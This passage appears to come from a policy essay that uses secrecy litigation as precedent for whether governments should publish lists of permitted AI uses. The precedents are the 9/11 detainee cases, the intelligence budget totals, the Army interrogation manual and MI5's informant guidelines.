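| The name of someone no longer of interest | The names of other detainees | Lines of inquiry that investigators tried and dropped |
| A lawyer's name | Enquiries to that lawyer | The client's name |
| A detainee's route into the country | The routes of the others | Which ways in work |
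| Evidence presented at a hearing | The organisation's knowledge of its own plans | What investigators have not discovered |

The third row comes from a second statement, *Supplemental Declaration of James S. Reynolds*, sworn in February. In it, Reynolds (2002) added that a detainee's importance could change. Investigators had lost interest in one man in November 2001 and regained it later that month.

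Reynolds also predicted harms that don't depend on a mosaic, because releasing a single name could cause them. Terrorists might threaten the detainee or his family, or stop dealing with him, which would end his usefulness as a source.

Watson's example of the routes depends much more on combining information. Chief Judge Becker (2002), in *North Jersey Media Group, Inc. v. Ashcroft*, set out Watson's reasoning in detail. How one man entered the country may reveal nothing important, but the routes of all the special-interest detainees could show terrorists which borders to avoid. At oral argument the government's lawyer described a hypothetical pattern that no single hearing would disclose, in which none of 30 terrorists had got in through Philadelphia and all 30 had got in through New York.

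Watson also opposed letting judges close hearings case by case, because the choice of cases and the evidence offered to justify closing them could show what investigators considered suspicious. He also thought immigration judges knew too little to recognise which facts were dangerous to disclose.

### Two rulings on the closed hearings

Newspapers challenged the closures in Michigan and New Jersey under the First Amendment, which the Supreme Court has read to give the public a right to attend criminal trials. To decide whether the right extends to another kind of proceeding, judges ask whether such proceedings have traditionally been open and whether openness helps them work well. If the right applies, the government must show a compelling reason for secrecy and a closure no broader than that reason requires.

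The Michigan case concerned Rabih Haddad, who had overstayed a tourist visa and ran an Islamic charity that the government suspected of funding terrorists. Security officers closed his hearing to his family, reporters and a member of Congress. In August 2002 the Sixth Circuit ruled unanimously for the newspapers. In *Detroit Free Press, et al. v. Ashcroft, et al*, Judge Keith (2002) found that deportation hearings had traditionally been open. He gave the public interest great weight because the government has nearly unlimited power over immigration and deportees have no right to a lawyer at public expense, so the press and public might be their only protection.

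Keith deferred to the officials' view that some information from the hearings could hamper the investigation, and he accepted that preventing terrorism was a compelling interest. He did not reject the mosaic theory, but he ruled against the blanket closure because it was too broad and no judge had made specific findings to justify it.

He also doubted that it would keep much from an adversary. Detainees and their lawyers could already discuss their cases, and a capable terrorist group would notice that one of its people had disappeared. The government also did not have to reveal much in court. To deport Haddad, it only had to prove that he had entered on a visa, that the visa had expired and that he was still in the country.

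Keith's broadest criticism was that officials could use the argument to close any public hearing, including a criminal trial. He refused to let "speculation" justify so drastic a restriction. By then the government had admitted that nothing disclosed in Haddad's first three hearings, all closed, threatened national security. Officials could still ask to close a particular hearing. The Sixth Circuit later declined to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Detroit Free Press Inc. v. Ashcroft*.

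Six weeks after Keith's ruling, the Third Circuit upheld the same closure order 2 to 1. Becker found the tradition of open deportation hearings too weak to create a constitutional right. Congress had never guaranteed public access, and the regulation that presumed openness dated only from 1964.

Becker also changed how the court judged the value of openness, since earlier rulings had considered only its benefits. He listed six, including public understanding and a check on corruption, and agreed that open deportation hearings provided all of them. But he insisted on counting the harm too, because otherwise the public could claim a right to attend even the CIA's internal discussions. After weighing the harms Watson predicted, he could not conclude that openness did more good than harm.

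Becker conceded that those predictions were "to some degree speculative" and that no concrete evidence showed that closed hearings had prevented an attack or would do so. The government lost in Michigan partly because it relied on speculation, but in New Jersey it never had to meet the stricter standard because the newspapers had not established a right of access. In the WNYC Studios interview, Pozen called this perhaps the most egregious use of the mosaic theory, because the court let the government close the whole group of hearings without examining any of them individually.

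The dissenting judge, Anthony Scirica, thought the mosaic claim "seems correct", even for a detainee's name. He would still have required the government to make that claim to an immigration judge in each case, behind closed doors. The immigration judge could defer substantially to officials and seal the entire record. Criminal courts already held private hearings on classified evidence. Scirica's procedure would have hidden the reasons for a closure, though outsiders might still have learned which hearings were closed. In May 2003 the Supreme Court declined to review the New Jersey case, which left the two circuits with conflicting rules.

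### The names and the missing public interest

Judge Gladys Kessler in Washington was the first to rule on the FOIA request for the names. In August 2002 she ordered the Justice Department to release the names of the detainees and their lawyers within 15 days, but let any detainee opt out. She allowed the department to withhold the dates and places of arrest and detention.

The department had relied mainly on Exemption 7(A), which covers law-enforcement records whose release "could reasonably be expected to interfere with enforcement proceedings". Kessler held that the mosaic theory belonged to Exemption 1 and could not justify a blanket refusal under 7(A).

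The D.C. Circuit reversed her order in June 2003, again by 2 votes to 1, and let the department withhold everything at issue. Judge Sentelle (2003), in *Center for National Security Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice*, held that deference depends on the danger to national security, not on which exemption an agency cites. He wrote that a complete list would give terrorists "a composite picture" of the investigation, even though a single name might look trivial. Attorney General Ashcroft (2003), in *Statement of Attorney General John Ashcroft*, welcomed the court's refusal to give terrorists a "virtual roadmap".

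Much of the danger Sentelle described came from the list being complete, because terrorists would learn which of their members the investigation had reached and which it had missed. An audited list of AI categories raises the same problem.

Exemption 7(A) requires a judge to decide only whether release could reasonably be expected to interfere with enforcement, so Sentelle did not weigh the public interest. Kessler had weighed it under a different exemption, 7(C), which protects privacy in much the way Exemption 6 does. She had found that the public's need to know whether the government was abusing its power outweighed the detainees' privacy. Because the majority upheld secrecy under 7(A), it did not need to consider 7(C), and her finding did not affect the outcome.

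The constitutional cases worked differently because judges must consider the value of openness when they decide whether a right of access exists. If it does, they must also ask whether a narrower closure would protect the secret. Under FOIA, they weigh the public interest only where an exemption's wording calls for it, as 7(C)'s does. But the New Jersey ruling shows that a judge can weigh the public interest and still allow secrecy by deferring heavily to the government on the harm.

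The coalition had argued that the constitutional test also applied to its own case. Sentelle replied that the First Amendment right covered criminal court proceedings and did not extend to records of an investigation. Keith had also distinguished investigative records from hearings that decide what happens to someone. A list of what an agency's AI may do is also not a hearing, so these rulings give little support for a constitutional right to see it.

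### Judge Tatel's dissent

Judge David Tatel accepted that the department could probably withhold some of the information, but objected that it had not shown which. The department had treated every detainee and every fact alike, although Reynolds had sworn that some of the material witnesses might know nothing useful. When the coalition sued, the department had charged only 108 detainees with any federal crime, and only one in connection with the attacks.

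Tatel asked what terrorists could learn from the name of a man they had never heard of. Sentelle answered that the man might have known the hijackers or attended their mosque, and that terrorists could learn about the investigation by tracing him. This is reasonable in principle, but the name reveals something only if such a connection exists. Tatel replied that Reynolds should have sworn to the connection, whereas the majority had supported it with a newspaper article about one detainee.

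They also disagreed about what terrorist groups already knew. The coalition had argued that the groups probably knew which of their members were in custody. Sentelle wrote that the court had "no way of assessing that likelihood" and that official confirmation would remove any doubt. He gave the example of a member whom the government had held briefly, released and kept under surveillance. If the group learned of his detention, he would become useless as a source. That harm is specific and plausible, and it justifies withholding his name, but it doesn't justify withholding hundreds of others.

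Tatel doubted that even a full list of detainees would accurately show where the investigation was focused, because investigators had questioned many more people than they detained. If they had detained two people in Detroit and questioned a thousand in Chicago, the list would lead terrorists to think the focus was Detroit.

He also wanted the court to consider each kind of fact separately. He thought the department might be able to justify withholding places of arrest, because they might reveal the investigators' strategy. But Reynolds had given no reason for withholding release dates. Together with arrest dates, they would show how long the government had held people, which was one of the things the coalition most wanted to know.

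The government had announced some of the arrests itself. Ashcroft, for example, had held a press conference about José Padilla and given the date and place of his arrest. Sentelle relied on *Sims*, in which the Supreme Court recognised that governments sometimes release secrets strategically, and added that a few disclosures did not make a complete list harmless. Tatel pointed out that in *Sims* the CIA's director had explained the strategy in a sworn statement. Here the explanation came from the department's lawyers, and Tatel thought courts owed deference to an agency's expertise, not to its lawyers.

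The judges also disagreed about releasing the lawyers' names. Sentelle thought reporters would call the lawyers and compile a list of their clients. Tatel noted that professional rules generally forbid lawyers to identify clients without consent, and that the department had already published the names of lawyers for the criminal defendants.

Tatel would have sent the case back so that the department could justify secrecy for each detainee or each reasonably defined group, in a private statement to the judge if necessary. Sentelle thought judges were in an "extremely poor position to second-guess" the department's predictions of harm, but Tatel did not consider it second-guessing to demand an explanation. *Freedom of Information Act in Post-9/11 World*, a 2003 law review article, treated the case as an early test of the law-enforcement exemptions and argued for more deference.

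Tatel's remedy would have forced the department to do the reasoning that the majority did for it. He did not discuss the risk that, if the department released the names of people it had cleared, a group whose missing member was not listed could infer that investigators were still interested in him. Officials could reduce this risk by also withholding some harmless names, but they would have to explain that choice to the judge.

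### What the Inspector General found

While the appeal was pending, the Justice Department's Inspector General investigated how the government had treated the immigration detainees. The report, *The September 11 Detainees*, is dated April 2003 and became public in early June, about two weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled.

It covered 762 people. Under a policy called "hold until cleared", the department kept them in custody until the FBI had ruled out links to terrorism. Officials had expected this to take days, but it took an average of 80 days. In New York, the FBI made little effort to distinguish people it suspected from those its agents had come across by chance.

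The Inspector General found some of the worst conditions at the Metropolitan Detention Center, a federal jail in Brooklyn that held 84 of the detainees. Staff locked them in their cells for at least 23 hours a day, and some guards repeatedly abused detainees physically and verbally. The jail limited calls to lawyers. When lawyers and relatives asked about a particular detainee, staff often told them, wrongly, that he was not there.

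Reynolds had sworn that the government had not denied anyone the right to talk to a lawyer, and the majority wrote that every detainee had access to lawyers and the courts and was free to contact the press. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2003) noted that the Inspector General had raised serious questions about those claims. The coalition had drawn the court's attention to the Inspector General's report on June 4, but the majority opinion does not mention it. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (2003) cited the report while urging the Supreme Court not to take the case. The Court declined to hear it in January 2004.

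These findings show some of the harm the secrecy did. As Tatel acknowledged, a list of names would not by itself have revealed any abuse, but it would have helped reporters and lawyers find the detainees and ask them about it. The totals and charges that the department had published could not do that. A list of AI categories would not reveal abuse by itself either. The public could learn from it that a model helps choose whom to detain, but not whether officials were using the model to hold the wrong people.

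The seventh step of the objection is that cleared overseers can provide most of the accountability. The Inspector General had access to what the public could not see, and he exposed the abuse without publishing a list of names. But by June 2002 only 74 of the immigration detainees were still in custody, and for most of the others his report came too late to shorten their detention.

The Inspector General did not investigate what al-Qaeda could have learned from the names, and because the department never released a complete list, no one could observe the result. The government's admission about Haddad's hearings is some evidence against the predicted harm, but it concerned only three hearings, and Watson feared what terrorists could learn from many. The finding about New York also weakens the claim that the names would map the investigation, since including people whom agents had met by chance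 would have been misleading. But a terrorist group could still have checked the list for one missing member.

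## The total of the US intelligence budget

The total of the US intelligence budget gives some chance to check a mosaic claim against what happened, which the detainees' names do not. Officials swore that a series of yearly totals could expose secret programmes, and judges accepted the claim. Congress later made the government publish the totals.

Most intelligence money is in the Defense Department's budget under other names. The CIA had no separate appropriation, and the government treated hiding its funds as an intelligence method. Members of Congress could read the real figures in classified annexes. Steven Aftergood, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, wanted the government to publish one number a year, the total for all the agencies.

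### How a series could expose a programme

George Tenet, who headed both the CIA and the wider intelligence community, made the mosaic claim under oath in *Declaration of George J. Tenet* (1998). He argued that, when judging a budget total, he had to consider what it would add to the facts that adversaries had already gathered, openly or by spying.

A foreign intelligence service can learn little from a single total, but with two it can see whether spending rose or fell. Tenet argued that a rise would show that Washington thought its existing programmes inadequate, and that a cut would show it thought them more than adequate. An adversary might also link a sharp increase to a particular project. The Congressional Research Service's 2007 report *Intelligence Spending* mentions the usual examples, the U-2 spy plane and reconnaissance satellites, which were expensive and could collect the most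 intelligence before their targets knew about them.

Tenet also argued that publishing the total could help reveal where the money was hidden. An analyst could add up the budget lines that might conceal intelligence funds and compare the sum with the official total. Each further total would help to test and refine the analyst's guess about which lines held the money.

A hypothetical example shows why a series of published totals reveals more than a single one. Suppose an analyst suspects 30 budget lines, each of which is either all intelligence money or none. There are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible combinations. If the lines change size every year and each published total rules out 99% of the remaining combinations, about 11 million are left after one total and about a thousand after three. After five, probably only the right one is left.

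The method works only if officials hide the money in the same budget lines every year. If they choose new lines each time, or hide funds in only part of a line, each total brings a new set of possibilities, and earlier totals no longer help narrow them down.

Aftergood's lawyer, Martin (1999), argued in *Plaintiff's Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Opposition to Summary Judgment* that the real budget was unstable in this way. She quoted James Woolsey, a former intelligence director, who had called the tactical military part of the budget a "loose amalgamation of activities" that could vary from year to year. The CIA had shown the court an unofficial budget estimate by John Pike as an example of what analysts could do with a total. She wrote that Pike had since tried to work back from two official totals to particular budget lines, and had failed.

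Pike worked for Aftergood's organisation and had no stolen documents, so a foreign service might have done better. Tenet said the CIA's own analysts studied foreign budgets in this way, but his public declaration gave no example of a secret they had uncovered from a total.

### Two releases and three refusals

In 1996 the Brown Commission, which Congress had created to review intelligence after the Cold War, unanimously recommended publishing the total appropriated and the total requested each year. President Clinton agreed that disclosing the appropriated amount would not in itself harm intelligence, but he left its release to Congress. Aftergood filed a FOIA request and then sued. On October 15, 1997, the day its sworn justification for withholding the figure was due in court, the CIA released the total for that fiscal year, $26.6 billion. Tenet said the disclosure did not jeopardise the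 agencies' missions and served "to inform the American people", according to Government Executive's *CIA Declassifies Budget* (1997).

In March 1998, after Aftergood threatened another suit, Tenet released that year's total, $26.7 billion. He later explained that a change of less than 0.4% was too small for an adversary to connect with any programme.

Tenet then refused to release either the request or the appropriation for 1999. Martin objected that his reasons applied equally to the first two totals, which had already shown adversaries a year-to-year difference. She also accused the CIA of trying to hide a significant increase from the public. If she was right about the increase, taxpayers had the most reason to ask about the very change that Tenet's theory made most dangerous to disclose.

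In its *Memorandum Opinion* of November 1999, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the refusal under Exemptions 1 and 3. The judge deferred to Tenet's view that releasing the total for a third consecutive year would provide "too much trend information". Martin had argued that the earlier releases showed totals were harmless, but the judge thought they showed that Tenet weighed each year's release carefully. On this reasoning, a government could publish two editions of a list of what its AI systems are permitted to do and lawfully refuse to publish a third.

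Aftergood next sought the total for 2002. Tenet (2003), in *Declaration of George J. Tenet*, compared it to the border of a jigsaw puzzle, which makes the other pieces easier to place. One piece he identified was his own statement to Congress, in an open hearing in October 2002, that counterterrorism made up nearly 10% of the CIA's 2002 budget request. He had judged that the public interest in this fact outweighed the damage from disclosing it, partly because he expected the total to stay secret.

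This mosaic claim was unusually specific, but it combined figures for different budgets. Tenet's percentage was a share of the CIA's request, whereas Aftergood wanted the total for all the agencies. To turn the percentage into dollars, an adversary would also have needed to know how much of the total went to the CIA.

Tenet also repeated the argument about trends. Aftergood replied, in a declaration posted by the Federation of American Scientists, that the government had not published the totals for the years before and after, so the 2002 figure could not reveal a year-to-year change. In *Plaintiff's Reply in Support of His Motion for Summary Judgment*, he added that the CIA had cited specific evidence against only one of his proposed facts.

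Judge Ricardo Urbina still ruled for the CIA in February 2004, under Exemption 3. In Secrecy News' *2002 Intel Budget Total Exempt from FOIA, Court Rules* (2004), Aftergood put the secret figure at around $35 billion and complained that the judge had not independently reviewed the CIA's claims. The CIA had now won two cases, only one of them at a time when the totals for neighbouring years were public.

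The CIA went on to defend the secrecy of budgets from 1947 to 1970. In *Declaration of John E. McLaughlin*, sworn in September 2004, the acting director argued that totals spanning decades would help foreign services locate clandestine funding. Aftergood answered that figures for 1953 to 1955 had been found in a former congressman's archives and had done no identifiable damage. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Public denied access to CIA's decades-old budget information* (2005), Judge Urbina gave this little weight because the law entrusts the judgement to the director. He made an exception for the CIA's 1963 budget, which it had already declassified by accident. The plaintiff's side wrote in *CIA Budget Revealed 42 Years Late* (2005) that this release had not compromised the funding mechanism for that year.

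### Congress requires publication

While Aftergood was losing in court, the 9/11 Commission recommended in 2004 that the government publish the total spent on national intelligence and the amount going to each agency. Congress left both out of that year's intelligence reform law, but in 2007 it required publication of the total. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) now coordinates the agencies. According to its *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*, the director must publish the amount appropriated for the National Intelligence Program, which covers the CIA, the NSA and other national agencies, within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year.

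A separate Military Intelligence Program supports tactical operations. No statute requires the Defense Department to publish the program's total, but it has disclosed figures going back to 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The table gives the amounts appropriated, in billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | National | Military | Combined | Change in combined total |
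|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 40.9 | – | – | – |
| 2007 | 43.5 | 20.0 | 63.5 | – |
| 2008 | 47.5 | 22.9 | 70.4 | +10.9% |
| 2009 | 49.8 | 26.4 | 76.2 | +8.2% |
| 2010 | 53.1 | 27.0 | 80.1 | +5.1% |
| 2011 | 54.6 | 24.0 | 78.6 | −1.9% |
| 2012 | 53.9 | 21.5 | 75.4 | −4.1% |
| 2013 | 49.0 | 18.6 | 67.6 | −10.3% |
| 2014 | 50.5 | 17.4 | 67.9 | +0.4% |
| 2015 | 50.3 | 16.5 | 66.8 | −1.6% |
| 2016 | 53.0 | 17.7 | 70.7 | +5.8% |
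| 2017 | 54.6 | 18.4 | 73.0 | +3.3% |
| 2018 | 59.4 | 22.1 | 81.5 | +11.6% |
| 2019 | 60.2 | 21.5 | 81.7 | +0.2% |
| 2020 | 62.7 | 23.1 | 85.8 | +5.0% |
| 2021 | 60.8 | 23.3 | 84.1 | −2.0% |
| 2022 | 65.7 | 24.1 | 89.8 | +6.8% |
| 2023 | 71.7 | 27.9 | 99.6 | +10.9% |
| 2024 | 76.5 | 29.8 | 106.3 | +6.7% |
| 2025 | 73.3 | 27.8 | 101.1 | −4.9% |

The totals that Tenet released in the 1990s included military intelligence, so they are comparable to the figures in the combined column. By 2007 the combined total was more than double the 1998 total.

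The government has also published its budget requests to Congress, since 2011 for the national programme and since 2012 for the military one. Tenet would not give even one number, but a foreign analyst can now usually collect four a year, two for each programme.

The military intelligence appropriation for 2026 was $30.9 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026). The national intelligence request for 2027 is $81.9 billion, the same as the year before, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). The military request rose 49%, from $33.6 billion to $50.0 billion.

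### Testing the prediction

Tenet released the 1998 figure because the total had barely changed. Of the 18 yearly changes in the table, only two were smaller than half a percent, and four were larger than 10%. The government has therefore published many changes of the kind he thought it dangerous to reveal.

A large change in the total can still mislead anyone who tries to infer from it what happened to a particular programme. The combined total fell by $7.8 billion in 2013, but ODNI's notes attribute $4.3 billion of that year's reduced spending to sequestration, a set of automatic budget cuts. An adversary who attributed the whole fall to decisions about particular intelligence programmes would have been mostly wrong.

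The 2027 military request is a harder case for advocates of disclosure. A foreign service can see that the Defense Department wants half as much again, and can search its public budget documents for the reason. The Department of War's (the department's secondary name) *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* states that releasing the total does not jeopardise the programme's classified activities. The department gave the same assurance with the 2026 appropriation. This assurance is weak evidence because it is a stock sentence, but officials who know the programme chose to publish the figure when no statute required it.

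Neither these announcements nor ODNI's account of the series mentions any harm from publishing earlier totals. Defenders of secrecy can reply that real harm would be secret. A foreign military might notice a rise in spending and improve its concealment, leaving American officials unsure why a source had stopped producing intelligence. If the officials did work out the cause, they would probably classify it.

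The strength of this reply depends on how likely the harm was supposed to be. Suppose that each yearly release had a 50% chance of causing harm, and that half of all such harms eventually became public through leaks, inquiries or memoirs. The chance of 19 releases passing without any publicly known harm would be 0.75¹⁹, or about 0.4%. If each release had only a 5% chance of causing harm, the figure would be 62%. The lack of publicly known harm is therefore good evidence against frequent harm but not against rare harm. It would not be evidence against either if such harms never became public.

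People with access to the secrets can provide better evidence. The Congressional Research Service report cites Stansfield Turner, who as intelligence director testified in 1977 that the budget had shown no "conspicuous bumps" over the previous decade. A 1991 Senate report said that, in the intelligence committee's experience, publishing the total every year since 1977 would have revealed no secrets. But the House intelligence committee, which also had access, warned in 1983 that adversaries can sometimes defeat an intelligence system as soon as they know it exists. All of them were judging a hypothetical series of published totals, before the large changes of recent years.

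An inspector general could now test the yearly totals in the way that a government could test a draft AI list, by checking whether they help analysts guess what is in the classified budget. Counterintelligence officers could also search captured or intercepted foreign assessments for any use of the totals. The inspector could publish the conclusion without describing the classified programmes.

### A changed total and a new category

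A list of permitted AI uses, like the budget total, can reveal something when it changes, but a new category reveals more than a new total. The intelligence budget combines hundreds of programmes, so increases and cuts can cancel out. If a $2 billion satellite project starts in the year that another of the same size ends, the total doesn't change. If one permitted AI use replaced another, the list would show both changes. The new entry would also name the kind of work, such as drafting messages for foreign audiences, while an extra $2 billion in the budget could pay for satellites, translators or office rent.

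The lack of visible harm from the budget series is therefore only limited support for publishing categories of permitted AI use. It is better support for a list of broad categories that seldom change than for a detailed list. A list does have the advantage of concealing scale, since an entry for offensive cyber work reads the same whether ten operators use the model or ten thousand.

Tenet was more willing to disclose categories of intelligence work than his argument about totals would suggest. He described a "paradox" dating from 1947, in which the more the government disclosed about how much it spent on intelligence, the less it could safely debate what the money was for. Officials had therefore kept the amounts secret and discussed objectives, priorities and even failings as openly as they could. Tenet evidently thought he could name counterterrorism as a kind of work, and even give its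 share of the CIA's budget request, while keeping its methods secret.

Opponents also feared that publishing the total would lead to demands for more disclosure. Once the public had one number, they argued, officials would have to explain what it covered, and the explanations would expose the programmes. The government did start publishing its budget requests as well. But in *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025), ODNI still ruled out disclosing any other classified figures for the programme. The amounts for individual agencies, which the 9/11 Commission wanted published, remain secret. A law requiring the government to publish categories of permitted AI use could set a similar limit on further disclosure.

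## Published lists of what interrogators and informants may do

Rules for what a government's own people may do are a closer precedent for a list of AI permissions than a budget total is. The United States has published its rules for military interrogators in full. Britain released part of its rules for informants only after campaigners sued, and it refused to list the crimes that informants may never commit. Officials in both countries warned that adversaries would exploit a list. Because these officials could describe how, their claims are easier to examine than most mosaic claims.

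### The interrogation manual

The Pentagon began rewriting its interrogation manual after the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a US-run jail in Iraq, became public in 2004. The next year Congress banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in US custody. Some defence officials wanted to keep part of the new manual secret so that captured fighters could not prepare for the techniques in it.

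Congress resisted a classified section in the military's new interrogation manual because it would cast doubt on whether the United States was obeying the Geneva Conventions, according to JURIST's *US military will not classify parts of new interrogation field manual* (2006). Human Rights Watch (2006) feared that a secret section would create separate rules for "enemy combatants" and raised this with Senators John McCain and Carl Levin, who pressed the Pentagon to back down. In June 2006 military officials said that the manual would have no classified section and that they would either publish the techniques meant for it or abandon them.

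The Army published the 384-page manual, FM 2-22.3, that September. It describes 19 techniques, 16 of them traditional. Hess (2006), in *Rumsfeld Interrogation Techniques Rejected In News Field Manual*, listed the three new ones as good cop/bad cop, "false flag" (interrogators pretend to come from another country), and separating a prisoner from the others for up to 30 days at a time.

These were the three that the Pentagon had considered putting in a classified appendix. General John Kimmons, the Army's head of intelligence, told reporters that the enemy "regularly reads our field manuals as a matter of course". Aftergood (2006), in *DoD Unveils Detainee Interrogation Policy*, quoted his reasons for publishing them anyway. The military wanted to be open, and it needed to work with allies who could not see all its classified documents. Kimmons also expected the techniques to leak, since the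 military would eventually release some of the prisoners it had used them on.

How much a prisoner gains from reading the manual depends on the technique. False flag works only if he believes the interrogators' story, so a prisoner who has read about it may see through it. Separation keeps him away from other prisoners whether or not he has read about it. He may take some comfort from the 30-day limit, but the limit is 30 days "at a time", so he can't count on the separation ending then.

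The manual contains far more detail than category disclosure would. In terms of the four levels set out earlier, it reveals permission and much of the configuration, and withholds only use. According to Marine Corps Times' *Army interrogation manual needs revisions to prevent torture, advocates warn* (2021), the manual gives interrogators phrases to use, such as "You know what can happen to you here?" An equivalent document for an AI model would include its standing instructions and some of its prompts.

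Because the text was public, outsiders could object to specific passages. A UN committee criticised Appendix M, which covers separation, for setting a four-hour minimum for sleep and allowing goggles or blindfolds and earmuffs. The State Department replied that four hours was a floor, and that the rule would not allow 40 continuous hours of interrogation with four hours' sleep on either side, according to the Juneau Empire's *Torture is illegal, but there’s the issue of Appendix M*. In May 2021 a group of rights organisations asked the defence secretary to remove techniques that play on a prisoner's fear or hopelessness. They also noticed that the 2006 edition had dropped some of the 1992 edition's prohibitions.

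### The law that keeps the manual public

At first the manual covered military interrogators and anyone else questioning prisoners in the military's facilities. In 2009 President Obama ordered other agencies to follow it, and in November 2015 Congress put that rule into law. The statute, reproduced by FindLaw (2024), bars officials from using an interrogation technique on anyone the US government holds in an armed conflict unless the technique is "authorized by and listed in" the manual. The FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and other federal law-enforcement bodies are exempt.

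The law also requires the manual to remain public and the defence secretary to publish any revision 30 days before it takes effect. An adversary therefore gets a month's warning of a new technique. The section was still in the U.S. Code, under *The Public Health and Welfare*, in March 2026.

Nobody seems to have measured whether prisoners who know the manual reveal less. The manual had been public for nine years when Congress made publication compulsory, which suggests that lawmakers had not seen serious damage. They may also have known of some damage and accepted it to help prevent torture.

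The manual's survival is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods that depended most on surprise may never have reached the final text. The Pentagon had said in June 2006 that it might abandon techniques rather than publish them. A law requiring publication of AI permissions could likewise lead agencies to give up some uses rather than list them, and whether that is a loss would depend on the use.

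### MI5's secret policy on crime

Informants inside terrorist groups often have to break the law. Joining a banned group is a crime, and an informant who avoids all other offences may come under suspicion and be in danger, as the Court of Appeal explained in *Privacy International & Ors v Secretary of State & Ors* (2021). MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has had internal guidelines on crimes by informants since the early 1990s.

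Britain also has reason to worry about how officials use informants. In 1989 gunmen from a loyalist paramilitary group murdered Pat Finucane, a Belfast solicitor, in front of his family. In 2012 a government-commissioned review by Sir Desmond de Silva found that state employees had actively furthered the killing and that others had then obstructed justice. De Silva still considered informants essential to fighting terrorism, but he wanted a strict framework for running them, with proper oversight.

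In November 2014 the prime minister, David Cameron, formally directed a senior judge to review how MI5 applied its guidelines. Cameron kept the direction secret on the grounds that revealing even its existence could damage national security. Its existence emerged during a separate lawsuit, and it became known as the Third Direction because two others to the same judge were already public.

Privacy International and Reprieve, two campaign groups, challenged it in June 2017, and two Northern Irish organisations joined them. The case went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence services. On March 1, 2018, Cameron's successor, Theresa May, published the direction. Privacy International's *Third Direction challenge* says she did so because the government faced having to defend the case. The government later released the guidelines too, with passages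 blacked out.

The visible text sets three conditions for using an informant who takes part in crime. The informant must be likely to supply information about serious crime, MI5 must have no other ready way to get it, and the need for the information must justify the offence. An authorisation gave no immunity. It recorded MI5's reasons, which MI5 could show to prosecutors to argue that a trial would be against the public interest.

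The released text does not list permitted or forbidden crimes. The campaigners' lawyer, Ben Jaffey, contrasted the text with draft guidelines from 1989 for police informants in Northern Ireland, which de Silva had published. The draft warned informants to expect prosecution for assault, extortion or serious damage to property. Because the government had not published similar limits for MI5, Jaffey said, his clients had to assume there were none.

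In December 2019, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled for the government by 3 votes to 2 in *Privacy International v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2019). The majority found that the Security Service Act 1989 gave MI5 an implied power to run informants who commit crimes. It also held that a government need not publish a policy when national security requires secrecy, and that no more of the guidelines could safely be published. The reasons for withholding the rest are in a closed judgment. Both dissenting members thought MI5 lacked the power but agreed with the closed judgment, according to a summary from the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2022).

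Jaffey also argued that Lord Evans, a former head of MI5, had revealed more of the policy in a radio interview on the first day of the hearing. The tribunal would not treat a retired official's words as official disclosure, which is also the American rule. In March 2021 the Court of Appeal unanimously upheld the decision on MI5's power (Hooper, 2021, *The Principle of Legality and Prerogative Power after the Third Direction Case*).

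The tribunal's members had seen the secret text and, unlike most American judges in FOIA cases, had worked through it with a lawyer of their own to decide what the public could see. Their agreement on the remaining redactions therefore deserves more weight than deference would. But in 2014 the government thought that revealing even the existence of the direction was too dangerous, and that prediction now looks weak. The government published the direction less than four years later, and the majority reported no resulting harm in its open judgment.

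### Why ministers would not list forbidden crimes

In September 2020, while the appeal was pending, the government introduced a bill to give the practice a basis in statute. The bill went further than MI5's guidelines because it made authorised crimes "lawful for all purposes". It also allowed many other bodies to authorise crimes, including police forces, the tax authority and the Food Standards Agency. It set no express limit on the kinds of crime they could authorise.

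The UK government's *Limits of Authorised Conduct*, a factsheet on the bill, said that a list of permitted or prohibited crimes would give criminals, terrorists and hostile states "a means of creating a checklist" for testing suspected informants. It then named one crime that officials might authorise, membership of a banned organisation, on the grounds that this was already public knowledge. Such an organisation can't use that crime to identify informants, because every genuine member also commits it.

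Ministers set out the argument more fully in a reply to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, printed in the committee's *Legislative Scrutiny* (2021). They wrote that groups do test suspected informants, and that a gang could order a suspect to commit a crime it knew the state would never allow. Some gangs might demand such a crime from every new recruit. An innocent member under suspicion might also commit an offence just to clear his name. Ministers argued similarly that gangs would force more children into crime if the law barred child informants from committing offences.

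The committee's original report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Legislative Scrutiny* (2020), had answered the checklist argument with examples from abroad. Canada's intelligence law has a power similar to the one in the bill, but it publicly rules out the following:

- causing death or bodily harm, intentionally or through criminal negligence
- perverting the course of justice
- violating someone's sexual integrity
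- torture, or cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment
- detaining anyone
- destroying or seriously damaging property in a way that endangers someone

In the United States, FBI guidelines forbid informants from taking part in any act of violence except in self-defence. Australian law does not protect participants in undercover operations if their conduct is likely to cause death or serious injury, or involves a sexual offence. These limits are published, so gangs can read them.

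The committee also thought the government's position inconsistent. Ministers said that the Human Rights Act already prevented anyone from authorising torture or a breach of the right to life, but a gang informed enough to consult a list of crimes could consult that Act instead. The bill also let ministers ban particular kinds of conduct by public order, which a gang could also use as a checklist.

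Ministers replied that comparisons with other countries were unhelpful and that Northern Ireland presented unique challenges. That may be true, since armed groups there have long experience of hunting for informants. But ministers did not cite any informant whom a gang had exposed by using Canada's list or the American or Australian rules. The committee had no evidence that the lists were harmless, and any harm could have stayed secret, as with the intelligence budget.

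### What a list adds to a gang's test

Bayes' rule shows how much a published limit could help a gang identify an informant. Suppose a gang thinks there is a 10% chance that a recruit is an informant and orders him to burn down a shop. A genuine recruit would refuse 20% of the time. Without a list, the gang guesses that an informant would refuse 50% of the time. With a list that forbids arson, it expects an informant always to refuse.

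| Order | Recruit's response | Gang's suspicion without a list | With a list |
|---|---|---|---|
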